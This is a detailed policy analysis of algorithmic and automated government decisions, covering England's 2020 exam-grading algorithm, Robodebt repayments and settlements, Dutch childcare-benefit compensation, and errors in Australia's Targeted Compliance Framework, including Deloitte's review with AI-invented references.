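The algorithm also lowered poorer pupils' grades more, compared with what their teachers had proposed. Halfon, citing the education department, told the hearing that it cut the share of pupils with a grade C or above by 10.42 percentage points in lower socioeconomic groups and 8.34 in higher ones. This does not in itself prove bias. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades rose most above past results at schools that had previously done badly, probably because their pupils had more room to improve. If those teachers were too optimistic,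 a fair correction would also be larger at those schools. Ofqual compared final grades with those of earlier years and found no widening of the gaps between ethnic and social groups.

### Ofqual's case that the method was fairer

In Ofqual (2020), a written statement to the committee, Taylor apologised for the distress but defended the algorithm as fairer than leaving teachers' grades alone. Some teachers grade much more generously than others, so without a correction, a pupil's grade would depend partly on which kind of school they attended. Taylor also argued that the adjustment had left private schools with less of an advantage than teachers' grades would have, though he gave the MPs no figures. That claim is compatible with the table above, which compares the algorithm's results with those of 2019.

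Taylor explained the public's rejection with the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students, but in a normal year 200 would have a bad day and get a B. The algorithm was in effect meant to reproduce those 200 Bs without the exam.

This is a reasonable argument about averages, but an exam gives each pupil the chance to be one of the 800. The algorithm picked the 200 using their position in a ranking and their school's past results. Taylor accepted that pupils had been right to reject this. He concluded that no grading method would keep public confidence unless pupils could affect their own result in a fair test.

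He also argued that a better algorithm would not have saved the policy, because pupils in Scotland had objected just as strongly even though teachers' grades were given more weight there. The Scottish case supports his view that the public would not have accepted a better algorithm. It is weaker evidence that Ofqual could not have helped the pupils with the most implausible grades, some of whom it had identified before results day.

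The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's head of research, told MPs that it had never mutated, and Taylor said in his statement that it had worked as intended. The grading algorithm mostly did what its designers had decided it should do, unlike Michigan's system, which could accuse someone of fraud even when the state's own records held a correct report. In October 2025 Johnson told the Covid inquiry that the algorithm had not worked, the BBC reported.

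### Why it took only four days

Students in England all got their A-level results on the same day, so whole classes could compare them within hours, and colleges could see that they had lost grades in every subject. One MP on the committee knew of a college where more than 70% of students had been downgraded. In Michigan and Australia, letters had gone out over months or years, and each recipient could think their case was an isolated mistake.

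Pupils and schools could also compare the algorithm's grade for each pupil with the teachers' grade, whereas someone with a Robodebt letter first had to find old payslips to show that the figure was wrong. Neither grade proved what a pupil would have got in the exam, but a fall from an A to a D was easy to understand and to show to a journalist or an MP.

The same teachers' grades made it possible to reverse the results as soon as Ofqual decided to stop. For GCSEs, the exam boards only had to replace one grade with another, according to Julie Swan, who was in charge of general qualifications at Ofqual. BTECs, which are vocational qualifications, needed more work. Pearson, the company that awards them, withdrew its results the evening before GCSE results day to bring them into line with the new policy, and for some students it still had to get information from their schools or colleges. As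 many as 450,000 students were potentially affected, and some were still waiting more than a week later.

Scotland's reversal made the English policy harder to defend, but the results still went out. The university timetable added pressure, because even a successful appeal could come too late to save a student's place. Under these conditions, the government reversed the policy four days after the results were released, though that interval does not measure how long it took to notice the problem. The reversal came five months after Ofqual first advised ministers.

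### What the reversal did not undo

Some students had missed the terms of their university offers on 13 August, and universities could not necessarily take them back when their grades were restored four days later. Taylor told the committee that many students were deferring their places, which would leave fewer places for the following year's applicants. He gave no figure for how many had lost a place altogether.

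The return to teachers' grades also produced the inflation that the algorithm had been meant to prevent.

| Share of A-level grades | 2019 exams | Algorithm, 2020 | Teachers' grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| A or above | 25.2% | 27.6% | 37.7% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 53.8% | 64.9% |
| C or above | 75.5% | 78.0% | 87.0% |

Pupils kept whichever grade was better, so the final results were at least as high as those in the last column. The share of grades at A or above rose by at least 12.5 percentage points in one year, compared with a change of about 1 point the year before. Taylor warned that universities might have to give these students extra support and that more of them might drop out.

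Private candidates, such as adult learners and home-educated pupils, gained little from the reversal if no school knew their work well enough to grade it. About 3,300 private candidates got an A-level grade, fewer than in a normal year. The others had to wait for the autumn exams.

Pupils whose teachers had graded cautiously perhaps had the best reason to feel cheated by the reversal. Ofqual had suggested that schools check their grades against past results. Some teachers took this to mean that they could not submit an A* if nobody at the school had earned one before, though Swan said the guidance contained no such rule. If the teachers in the example had entered their best pupil for a B for that reason, she would have had a B both from the algorithm and after the reversal, while pupils at a school with more optimistic teachers would have got their A*s back.

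David Blow, a member of Ofqual's advisory group, wanted schools to submit new grades without reference to past results, but Ofqual did not allow this. Swan questioned whether an inflated grade was an advantage, since it could put a student on a course they were not ready for. Schools could ask the exam boards to correct a mistake, but a student who thought the teachers had been too strict could not appeal. One committee member, David Simmonds, said he was getting more complaints about the reversal than he had about the original results.

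## Repaying and compensating people in the Netherlands and Australia, 2019 to 2026

Australia stopped Robodebt's averaging in November 2019, a month after the highest Dutch administrative court had abandoned the all-or-nothing approach. Both governments then had many old decisions to undo. Australia used its own records to identify whom it had to repay, and began paying about eight months after it stopped the averaging. The Netherlands asked parents to apply and examined their cases one by one. It had completed almost all of these assessments by the end of 2025, but thousands of parents were still waiting for part of their compensation in late 2026.

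### Australia's refunds and the first settlement

On 29 May 2020 the Australian government announced that it would refund what people had paid towards debts calculated wholly or partly from averaged income. It expected to return A$721 million on about 470,000 debts, and the first refunds went out in July. Most people didn't have to apply or prove anything, because the department had records of which debts involved averaging and how much each person had paid. The government also cancelled the debts still outstanding.

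Some of the people who got refunds had presumably received too much in benefits. The department could have identified them only with the fortnightly pay records it had failed to collect. Gathering those records could have taken years, while everyone else waited for money that the state had no right to keep.

A refund returned only what the department had taken. People who wanted more had to rely on a class action filed in November 2019. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that it was launched by Katherine Prygodicz, whom the department had twice chased for a debt of more than A$14,000. The government settled a year later, agreeing to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*.

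Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved this settlement in June 2021. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected the A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of just under A$2,000 each.

The A$112 million was 15% of the money taken, roughly three years' interest at 5% a year. That was reasonable compensation for being without the money for a while, but it was little help to somebody who had lost a home or become ill because of the debt.

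### A second settlement after the Royal Commission

The judge who approved the first settlement did not have the evidence that the Royal Commission published in July 2023 about what officials had known. In September 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement and added new claims, mainly that officials had deliberately misused their power. The government agreed to a second settlement a year later, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved it on 23 June 2026 (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

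| Date | Event | Time since the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2020 | The government announces refunds | 6 months |
| July 2020 | The first refunds go out | About 8 months |
| November 2020 | First settlement | 1 year |
| September 2024 | Lawyers appeal against the first settlement | 4 years 10 months |
| September 2025 | Second settlement | 5 years 10 months |
| 23 June 2026 | The court approves the second settlement | 6 years 7 months |
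| End of 2026 | Payments from the second settlement are due | 7 years 1 month |

About 125,000 registered claimants are to share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. Some will get a fixed sum and others an amount assessed individually. The people who represented the group in court get between A$20,000 and A$25,000 each for the inconvenience. The settlement costs the government A$548.5 million in total, including up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and about A$60 million for distributing the money.

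The 125,000 are about 29% of the 433,000 people the government had pursued. Some of the others may not have qualified, but part of the difference is probably due to people who never registered. The 2020 refunds had avoided this problem by starting from the department's list of debts.

SBS News puts the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The refunds and the two settlements add up to A$1.4 billion. The other A$1 billion seems to be debts that the government cancelled, which it had never been entitled to collect. The refunds weren't a real loss to the state either, since it was giving back other people's money. The two settlements alone come to about A$660 million.

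Omni Bridgeway, which financed the second round of litigation, had claimed a commission of A$71 million. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that a court halved the commission and that the company appealed in August. Such commissions usually come out of the claimants' money, so the appeal could still affect what they receive.

The claimants also risked losing money to the benefits system, because a lump sum can count as income and reduce a person's benefits, and the state can sometimes recover benefits from people who later receive compensation. In September 2026 ministers announced a law to protect the payments from income tests and tax. Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill on 17 September, a week after its introduction, and it received royal assent the next day, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation)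 Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX's machine-written summary of the bill covers the income tests and recovery rules but does not mention income tax, so the tax exemption may depend on a separate measure.

AAP News reported that the payments were due before the end of 2026. By early December, no news outlet had reported that they had begun.

### What a Dutch parent can claim

In December 2020, days after the parliamentary report on the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. It had at first expected several thousand victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). More than 68,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023.

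A new organisation within the finance ministry, known by its Dutch initials, UHT, handles the applications. It begins with a quick check, the first test, and pays €30,000 to parents whom it recognises as victims at that point. Next comes a full assessment. A case handler goes through the records year by year, asks for the parent's own account and, if the parent was a victim, apologises on behalf of the government. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report, explains how UHT calculates the damages:

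- for material damage, 25% of the amount by which the authority disadvantaged the parent;
- for distress, €500 for every half-year from the first bad news about the allowance to the decision on the full assessment.

The parent in the earlier example lost €13,650 in allowance over a missing €190. Suppose the first letter came in April 2014 and the decision on compensation in April 2024. The parent would be due €3,413 for material damage and €10,000 for ten years of distress. Adding the lost €13,650 brings the total to €27,063, which is below the minimum, so the parent receives €30,000. UHT could have taken almost three more years to decide without owing this parent more.

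Most recognised parents are in that position:

| Basic compensation | Parents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 26,532 | 61% |
| €30,001 to €60,000 | 11,704 | 27% |
| €60,001 to €90,000 | 3,574 | 8% |
| More than €90,000 | 1,864 | 4% |

The average is about €40,400. Parents who think their losses were larger can claim further damages after the full assessment.

The government also dealt with parents' debts, because creditors could otherwise have taken the compensation straight away. Public bodies wrote off €1.06 billion. Sociale Banken Nederland paid off private debts for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921 per parent, according to the state secretary's answers to the Dutch House of Representatives in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). A further 242 parents used an emergency procedure to prevent an eviction or the seizure of their property. By March 2026 UHT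 and its partners had dealt with 99% of the parents who had public debts or had reported private ones.

Municipalities offer help with housing, income, work, family and health. Three municipalities with many affected families still had waiting lists in early 2026. Children of recognised parents get their own payment, which depends on their age and averages about €7,000. By the end of 2025 the government had paid it to 115,368 children.

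Parents who have moved abroad get less protection. Their support team helps about 1,700 parents in 45 countries, half of whom live in Belgium. Foreign creditors generally don't have to pause debt collection, and a parent may lose local benefits because the compensation counts as income or wealth. The Dutch government has exempted the money from such rules at home but considers it unrealistic to agree similar exemptions with all those countries, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter of 3 July.

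### Five years of assessments

At first, applications arrived much faster than UHT could assess them.

| Date | Applications | Assessments completed | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2021 | 31,325 | 1,607 | 29,718 |
| End of 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 | 38,982 |
| End of 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 | 33,465 |
| End of 2024 | 69,251 | 57,479 | 11,772 |
| End of 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 | 359 |

UHT caught up largely by increasing its full-time staff from 420 in January 2021 to 2,320 four years later. It also uses algorithms to work out who belongs in which scheme and the next step in each file. People make the decisions, and an internal team checks samples of the results.

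The 69,218 completed assessments include 9,062 cases in which the parent chose not to have a full assessment. Of these parents, 3,337 were content with the €30,000, and 5,286 gave up after UHT did not recognise them in the first test. UHT recognised 43,753 parents, 63% of the total.

The first test was meant to get money to victims quickly, but it missed many of the people whom UHT later recognised. By March 2026, 14,805 parents, about a third of all those recognised, had failed it and then passed the full assessment. They received the €30,000 only after this slower procedure. Some of the 5,286 who gave up after the first test might also have passed the full assessment. The ministry says the results differ because a full assessment allows more time, uses more information and gives more weight to the parent's story.

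Parents also filed 19,903 objections to decisions under the schemes, of which 8,703 were still open at the end of 2025. Almost half of the finished objections ended without a formal decision, often because the two sides had settled. UHT agreed at least partly with the parent in 37% of the objections it formally decided. By law, UHT must decide an objection within 18 weeks when an advisory committee takes part and UHT uses its one extension. In late 2025, the committee alone took an average of 21 weeks after receiving the full file.

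A parent who is kept waiting too long can ask a judge to set a deadline, with a penalty payment if UHT misses it. By the end of 2025, judges had set 17,937 deadlines and UHT had missed 14,083 of them, or 79%. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. The state secretary accepted that the system for further damages had not complied with the law because it had been unable to help so many parents on time.

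The Netherlands could not simply have copied Australia's refunds. Robodebt's fault was in a calculation, so Australia could identify the people to repay from a list of the affected debts. The Dutch authority had wronged parents in several ways, and its files often did not record why. Still, the government could probably have found many of the parents whose allowance the authority had set at zero. Repaying them first, without requiring them to apply, would have left fewer cases for UHT to examine by hand. It would also have meant repaying some people who had never been entitled to the money, as Australia's refunds probably did.

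| | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| How the state found people | From its own records of averaged debts | Parents applied, and officials assessed each case |
| People repaid or recognised | About 381,000 | 43,753 |
| Average first payment | Just under A$2,000 | €40,400 |
| What it covered | The money taken | The damage and distress as well, with a minimum of €30,000 |
| Still unfinished in late 2026 | Payments from the second settlement | Objections and claims for further damages |

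The Dutch payments are far larger. Australia mainly refunded what people had paid and left compensation for further harm to the courts, while the Dutch scheme tried to do both at once. This partly explains the difference in speed. Australia's second settlement, which had to address the further harm, is taking more than seven years.

### Where the €11.6 billion goes

The Dutch government has set aside about €11.6 billion for the whole operation. By the end of 2025 it had paid about €1.7 billion of this, or 15%, in basic compensation. Much of the rest has gone, or will go, to families in other ways.

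Total spending to the end of 2025 was about €6.9 billion. The averages that the state secretary gave the House of Representatives are enough for a rough estimate of where some of it went:

| Spending to the end of 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Basic compensation to 43,753 parents | €1.7 billion |
| Payments to 115,368 children, at about €7,000 each | €0.8 billion |
| Private debts, current and already paid | €0.2 billion |
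| Further damages for 3,300 parents, if all received the average of one route | €0.25 billion |
| Everything else | Almost €4 billion |

"Everything else" presumably includes support from municipalities, payments to former partners, schemes for people who had trouble with other benefits, penalties for late decisions and running costs, and may also include money for public bodies that wrote off debts. The running costs are large. UHT expects to need about €270 million in 2026 for its remaining work on the other schemes, with a third fewer staff than a year earlier, and the committee that advises on objections needs almost €30 million.

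The Dutch government has budgeted about €4.3 billion for 2026 and later years. Further damages account for €2.4 billion (55%), other payments and support for families for 20%, and running costs for about €1.1 billion (25%).

### Did 20,000 parents get money by mistake?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. According to NL Times' summary, NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the operation and on internal emails and memos. If the figure is right, almost half of the recognised parents should not have qualified.

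The dispute is about the "stop letter" that the tax authority was supposed to send parents before it stopped an allowance, so that they could show that nothing was wrong. The government had decided that stopping the allowance without this letter was a form of bias, which entitled a parent to compensation. UHT believed parents who said they had never received one. NRC's sources said that many of these parents were in the authority's record of the letters, and that officials had warned about this from the beginning.

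Successive state secretaries knew of the records but did not let UHT use them to assess parents, according to the same sources. The ministry said it had given priority to the parents' accounts because people widely assumed the records were incomplete. The government's auditors confirmed that the records existed and saw no reason to doubt their accuracy. Parliament received the auditors' report on 6 February 2026, according to 1848.nl, a site that collects parliamentary documents. By then UHT had finished nearly all the assessments.

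Sandra Palmen, the state secretary who had to reply, had written the 2017 memo as an official advising the tax authority to compensate the Dadim parents. In her letter of 3 July 2026, she called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. The records show that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent responded. A missing response could also support only one of five criteria for bias. The others included demanding too many documents and refusing the allowance over the slightest irregularity, so a parent who had received the letter could still be a victim.

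She also argued that nobody could count the parents who had qualified only because of a missing letter, since UHT did not record this as a separate ground. Counting them would mean repeating every full assessment, which she refused to do because it would delay the operation and frighten parents who had the government's promise that they could keep the money.

Her first argument is good. A parent could not respond to a letter that the authority sent to an old address, and a parent who did receive one could still lose everything because of €190. But this shows only that some of the 20,000 may have been victims for another reason, and it does not explain why UHT should have ignored the records altogether. The ministry's inability to count these cases also results from how it kept its files, so it is not evidence against NRC's figure.

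NRC's figure also has weaknesses. It comes from insiders, some of whom had presumably lost the internal argument about the letters, and it apparently isn't based on a fresh review of the files. The ministry could re-examine a random sample of a few hundred cases and promise that nobody in the sample would lose money. Some cases would remain doubtful, as Palmen says, but the result would at least show whether the true number is closer to 2,000 or 20,000.

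If 20,000 parents each received at least €30,000 by mistake, the basic payments cost at least €600 million, about 5% of the total budget. The full cost would be higher because recognition also gives a family access to debt relief, payments for the children and further damages. Palmen is looking into whether the letter records could limit the additional payments. UHT already uses them when parents object or go to court.

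The alleged errors also make it harder to judge how accurate the first test was. If the full assessment was too generous, some of the 14,805 parents counted as missed by the first test were not victims, and that test was more accurate than it seems.

A generous standard was defensible after a scandal in which the authority had demanded perfect paperwork from parents. Paying €30,000 to the wrong person is a smaller injustice than turning away a family that the state has ruined. The generous standard should also have made the assessments fast, but they still took five years. Parents had to tell their story and officials had to go through every year of their records, while one of the few documents that could have settled a disputed point was off limits.

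### The backlog in claims for further damages

At first, parents had to take claims for further damages to a committee that assessed each loss individually. The ministry estimated that clearing the queue of about 9,000 parents this way would take another ten to twenty years. In January 2025 a committee under Van Dam advised the government to use fixed sums for common kinds of damage, with two routes for claiming them. The government adopted the plan, as it explained in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026). Both routes have been open to all parents with further damages since late 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer (2025).

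Parents can seek damages through the foundation SGH, which Princess Laurentien set up, or through MijnHerstel, a government website. At SGH, parents tell their story to a trained volunteer, who writes it down, and analysts then work out the damages. On MijnHerstel, parents themselves say what they think they can claim. Both use the same fixed sums and aim for a signed settlement.

Since the summer of 2026, parents whose losses exceed the fixed sums have been able to ask for an individual calculation. Those who do so again bear the burden of proof, and have to make it plausible that the trouble with the allowance caused the loss and show how large it was. That may be unavoidable for a claim about a failed business, but parents now have to find evidence from ten or more years ago.

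By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed further damages, and the ministry expected a total of about 26,000. It had extended the deadline in stages from March 2025 to March 2026, and parents whose assessment is not yet final have longer. The claims can be worth more than the basic compensation. SGH's settlements averaged over €76,000 from the summer of 2024 to March 2026.

The Dutch government wants to finish all financial compensation by the end of 2027. On 18 September 2026 Palmen told parliament that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to reach at least 675, as reported in Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Starting in October 2026, completing about 10,000 cases would take until the end of 2027 at 675 a month and until the summer of 2029 at 300 a month.

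SGH has missed its targets before. The ministry once hoped for 14,000 settlements a year, then dropped that as unrealistic and agreed on 4,650 for 2026, or almost 390 a month. SGH fell short in 2025 partly because fewer parents came to it than expected. It now has the opposite problem, and parents wait 180 days before it takes up their claim, according to a newspaper report cited by the MP Moinat in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026).

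Parents can start MijnHerstel at once and may have an offer within a month, while SGH takes about three months after any wait to start. Four out of five still choose SGH, though the ministry had hoped most would choose MijnHerstel. These parents lost their money after filling in government forms, and many would probably rather talk to a person outside the ministry. MijnHerstel had also produced only about 75 signed settlements by July 2026, so parents had few earlier cases to reassure them.

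Since September the government has in principle moved parents to MijnHerstel if they were still in the old committee's queue and had not chosen a route. They can still switch to SGH under certain conditions. Palmen has set up a task force to speed up the process, and warned that its measures may require more of parents and their lawyers.

In a debate on 14 October 2026, MPs from several parties complained that they still saw no concrete action. Some suggested taking the simple cases first, which would help many people quickly but leave the families with the most complicated losses waiting longest. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the end-2027 target was by then expected to be missed, and that Palmen said a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

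### Losses that money cannot reverse

These schemes cannot undo some of the damage, such as the years that families spent apart. NL Times lists divorces and the removal of children from their parents among the consequences of the Dutch repayment demands.

It is much harder to say how many of these removals the scandal caused. Courts take children into care for a combination of reasons. A debt of €30,000 can contribute by leading to eviction or wearing down a parent who was barely coping, but some of the families had serious problems before the tax authority's first letter. Counting all the victims' children who went into care would therefore overstate the effect. Comparing the victims with similar families the tax authority had not pursued would give a better estimate, but it could not show whether the scandal caused a particular removal.

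The same difficulty applies to education. MPs asked whether the children of victims had more often fallen behind or dropped out. Palmen answered that there were no data, because UHT and the student finance agency have no legal basis for exchanging this information, and that such data would not show the reason. She is right about individual students, but comparing groups could still be informative. Meanwhile, a child who was ten when the authority stopped the Dadim parents' allowances in April 2014 was 22 by April 2026.

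In Australia, SBS News and AAP News report that people died by suicide as a result of Robodebt. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the timing of a debt letter cannot establish how much it contributed, but that uncertainty does not make the debts irrelevant.

Kath Madgwick, whom Justice Beach thanked for her part in the class actions, lost her son Jarrad in 2019. In the petition *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, she writes that he received notice of a debt on 30 May and took his own life within hours. She contested the debt, and the minister had it waived after his death. She says the government now cites that waiver as a reason to exclude her from the class action, which would deny her compensation through it.

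MPs also asked Palmen how many Dutch parents had received enough help to get on with their lives. She said she could not give a number, and that it was ultimately up to the parents to pick up their lives again with the money and support they had received.

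## Australian systems paused after Robodebt, 2018 to 2026

The Robodebt Royal Commission published its report on 7 July 2023. That September, outside lawyers told another Australian department that it might be cancelling unemployment benefits unlawfully. The department stopped these cancellations about ten months later, whereas Robodebt had continued for five years after the first legal advice. The lawyers noticed the fault while advising on something else, and the department had not been looking for it. By then, the department had known about other errors in the same software for more than three years.

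The cancellations were part of the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of penalties for jobseekers that began on 1 July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework. Services Australia, formerly Human Services, pays the benefits and decides on the financial penalties.

### From a missed appointment to a cancelled benefit

People who claim unemployment benefits must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Private companies contracted by the government set most of these tasks and report anyone who misses one. The person's benefit can then be suspended automatically. Payments resume in full once the person gets back in touch, but someone who doesn't do so within four weeks can lose the benefit altogether.

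A person without a valid reason also gets a demerit. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. If so, they enter the Penalty Zone (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). The next failure costs them one week's benefit, and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the benefit, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. Someone on A$715.10 a fortnight, the lowest standard rate in 2025, would lose about A$1,430 over those four weeks.

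Suspensions are far more common than these cancellations. They affect nearly 240,000 people every three months, according to ACOSS (2025), the national council of welfare organisations.

### Software errors that took years to fix

The department found five errors in the software between 2020 and 2024.

| Found | What the software did wrong | People affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, from July 2018 | 1,165, including the next error | August to September 2023 |
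| June 2021 | Kept people there too long after a policy change in December 2020 | Included above | August to September 2023 |
| February 2024 | Kept people there after officials had removed a demerit | 73 | April 2024 |
| May 2024 | Moved people there before Services Australia had assessed them, from July 2018 | 88 | June 2024 |
| September 2024 | Gave people two days too few to reconnect | Unknown in November 2024 | Department paused these cancellations |

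The department's IT staff found the first error about 40 months before it was fixed. The staff who ran the program did not learn until their checks in July 2023 that the first two errors had caused people to receive wrong penalties. The IT staff may have seen a technical fault without knowing how it affected anyone's benefit. The repair then caused the third error.

### One word in the law

The second kind of fault began on 8 April 2022, when a change in the law took effect. Until then, Services Australia had to reduce or cancel the benefit of anyone in the Penalty Zone who had persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. The amendment changed "must" to "may", and officials now also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

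The software still cancelled a person's benefit as soon as an official recorded that they had no reasonable excuse, so nobody took the extra step.

Services Australia had nearly found the problem a year earlier. In April 2021 it asked the employment department what removing "must" would mean, and said it was "critically important" to meet. The department replied that the bill would support existing processes, not change them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Within the department, policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how much of the process was automated, while the lawyers assumed policy staff understood what the new wording required.

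Routine checks could not easily catch this mistake because both agencies mainly checked whether decisions followed their guidance, which contained the same mistake as the software. The outside lawyers were apparently the first to compare the process with the law.

The department took almost six weeks to ask the lawyers for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July. By then it had made 985 unlawful decisions about 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). If the decisions were spread evenly over the 27 months, about 350 came after the lawyers' first warning, including more than 100 after the draft advice.

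The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused cancellations in September 2023, but was sure that the department knew enough to do so by March 2024. There is a good case for September 2023. The department was cancelling only about 36 benefits a month in this way, so a pause would have cost the state very little even if the cancellations had turned out to be lawful, while each unlawful one took four weeks' income from someone already below the poverty line.

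### Was the government faster the second time?

| | Robodebt | Cancellations without discretion |
|---|---|---|
| First unlawful decisions to the stop | 4 years 7 months | 2 years 3 months |
| First legal warning to the stop | 5 years | About 10 months |
| Outside lawyers' draft advice to the stop | 15 months | About 4 months |
| Stop to the first repayments | About 8 months | More than 11 months |

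The employment department stopped sooner at every stage, but it had much less money at stake. Robodebt was supposed to save billions of dollars, while the 985 cancellations were worth perhaps A$1.4 million.

The department's response to the fifth software error is better evidence of change. The error affected people who had not reconnected within four weeks, and the department was cancelling more than 80,000 benefits a year under that rule. It paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024, the same month it identified the error. Another 45 people still lost their benefits after the pause because the department had not fully stopped the software from cancelling them.

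The department was slower to disclose the July pause. It made no announcement, and first mentioned the pause publicly in a set of statistics on 28 November 2024, a day after briefing the Ombudsman's office. That was better than misleading the Ombudsman, as officials had done over Robodebt, but for almost five months the people affected had no reason to ask for their money. In February 2025, seven months after the department had stopped making cancellations, Services Australia was still warning jobseekers that their next failure could lead to one.

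Robodebt even delayed one safeguard. The 2022 law also required the department to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on fairness, privacy and human rights in automated services. Stuart Robert, by then employment minister, had presented it as an assurance that the services would be run ethically. The department had a draft when the Royal Commission reported, but delayed adopting it to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman pointed out that the department could have adopted the rules and revised them later. According to DEWR, the rules were still a draft in October 2026.

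### Repaying 604 people

The department began contacting the 964 people on 5 June 2025. Officials reviewed each case and recommended compensation only where they thought a lawful decision would have left the benefit in place. By 1 December 2025 they had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80.

That is an average of A$1,445, or about four weeks' benefit, so most people probably got back little more than the benefit they had lost. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid a late fee had to make a separate claim.

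The department argued that the compensation scheme it used required an individual assessment of each person's loss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair because the department had made the mistake but left people to find information about events up to three years old. The first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened, and letters announcing compensation did not state the amount.

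The officials were also trying to work out how a discretion would have been used when nobody had used it, and there may be no reliable way to do that. The department could have avoided the question cheaply by paying the other 313 people the average amount, which would have cost about A$450,000 in total.

First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of the people using the employment service. They may have been more likely to reach the Penalty Zone, so these figures don't show that the software treated them differently at the last step. But the missing discretion would have been an official's last chance to consider, for instance, how hard it is to attend appointments from a remote community.

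### The Deloitte review and its invented references

In December 2024 the government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the software. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) concluded that nobody could vouch for the decisions the system produced. Programmers had repeatedly added quick fixes instead of changing the underlying rules, which left thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code. Any further change was therefore likely to cause more errors.

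Deloitte also objected to the department's use of the term "IT defects" for three incidents. In two of them, the code did what its designers had intended in 2018, but they had translated the policy into software incorrectly. Testing whether software follows its specification will not detect a mistake in the specification.

The version of the review published in August 2025 cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used generative AI, and it refunded the last instalment of its roughly A$440,000 fee. Its chief executive apologised in a letter to the department (Deloitte, 2025) and accepted that staff had not followed the firm's review and oversight processes.

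DEWR's page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), which introduced the corrected report, described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The department corrected and replaced the report again in February 2026.

Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. This is plausible for its most important findings, because the Ombudsman independently found that the software left no room for discretion, and the department confirmed the 45 cancellations after the pause. The criticism of the code depends much more on Deloitte's own work, so a reader has to trust a firm that did not check its references. The corrected statement also gives the wrong monthly average for suspensions, 48,667, which is the total for three months divided by four.

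The review also did not cover Services Australia's systems or decisions made by people, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025).

### Restarting the penalties in 2026

The department had meanwhile paused more penalties. In March 2025, ACOSS (2025) reported that the newly disclosed failures had affected more than 10,000 people.

| Penalty | Paused | Position in late 2026 |
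|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Due to resume in early 2027 |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed on 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for losing a job through one's own conduct | 5 March 2025 | Due to resume in early 2027 |
| Reduction for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Due to resume in early 2027 |
| Suspension for missing an ordinary obligation | Never | Continued throughout |

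On 26 October 2026 the department also resumed suspensions for people who refuse suitable work or fail to start a job they have accepted. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), the head of the department, had made both restarts conditional on successful testing, software changes and better guidance for officials. The other penalties are to stay paused until the department has built in human decisions where the law requires them.

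Duggan mainly argued that the department has a duty to apply the law as Parliament enacted it. This argument has some force, since an official who can pause a penalty indefinitely can in effect repeal it. Duggan also said the framework helps connect people with jobs, but the statement includes no figures on whether fewer people found work during the two years without these cancellations. That comparison would be relevant evidence, though imperfect because the job market changed and suspensions continued.

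Five organisations on the department's advisory group opposed the restart. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they complained that the department had not answered their questions about whether the framework, including the suspensions, was lawful. They also said people routinely waited more than three hours on the helpline to contest a penalty. They wanted the government to abolish the framework and compensate everyone affected.

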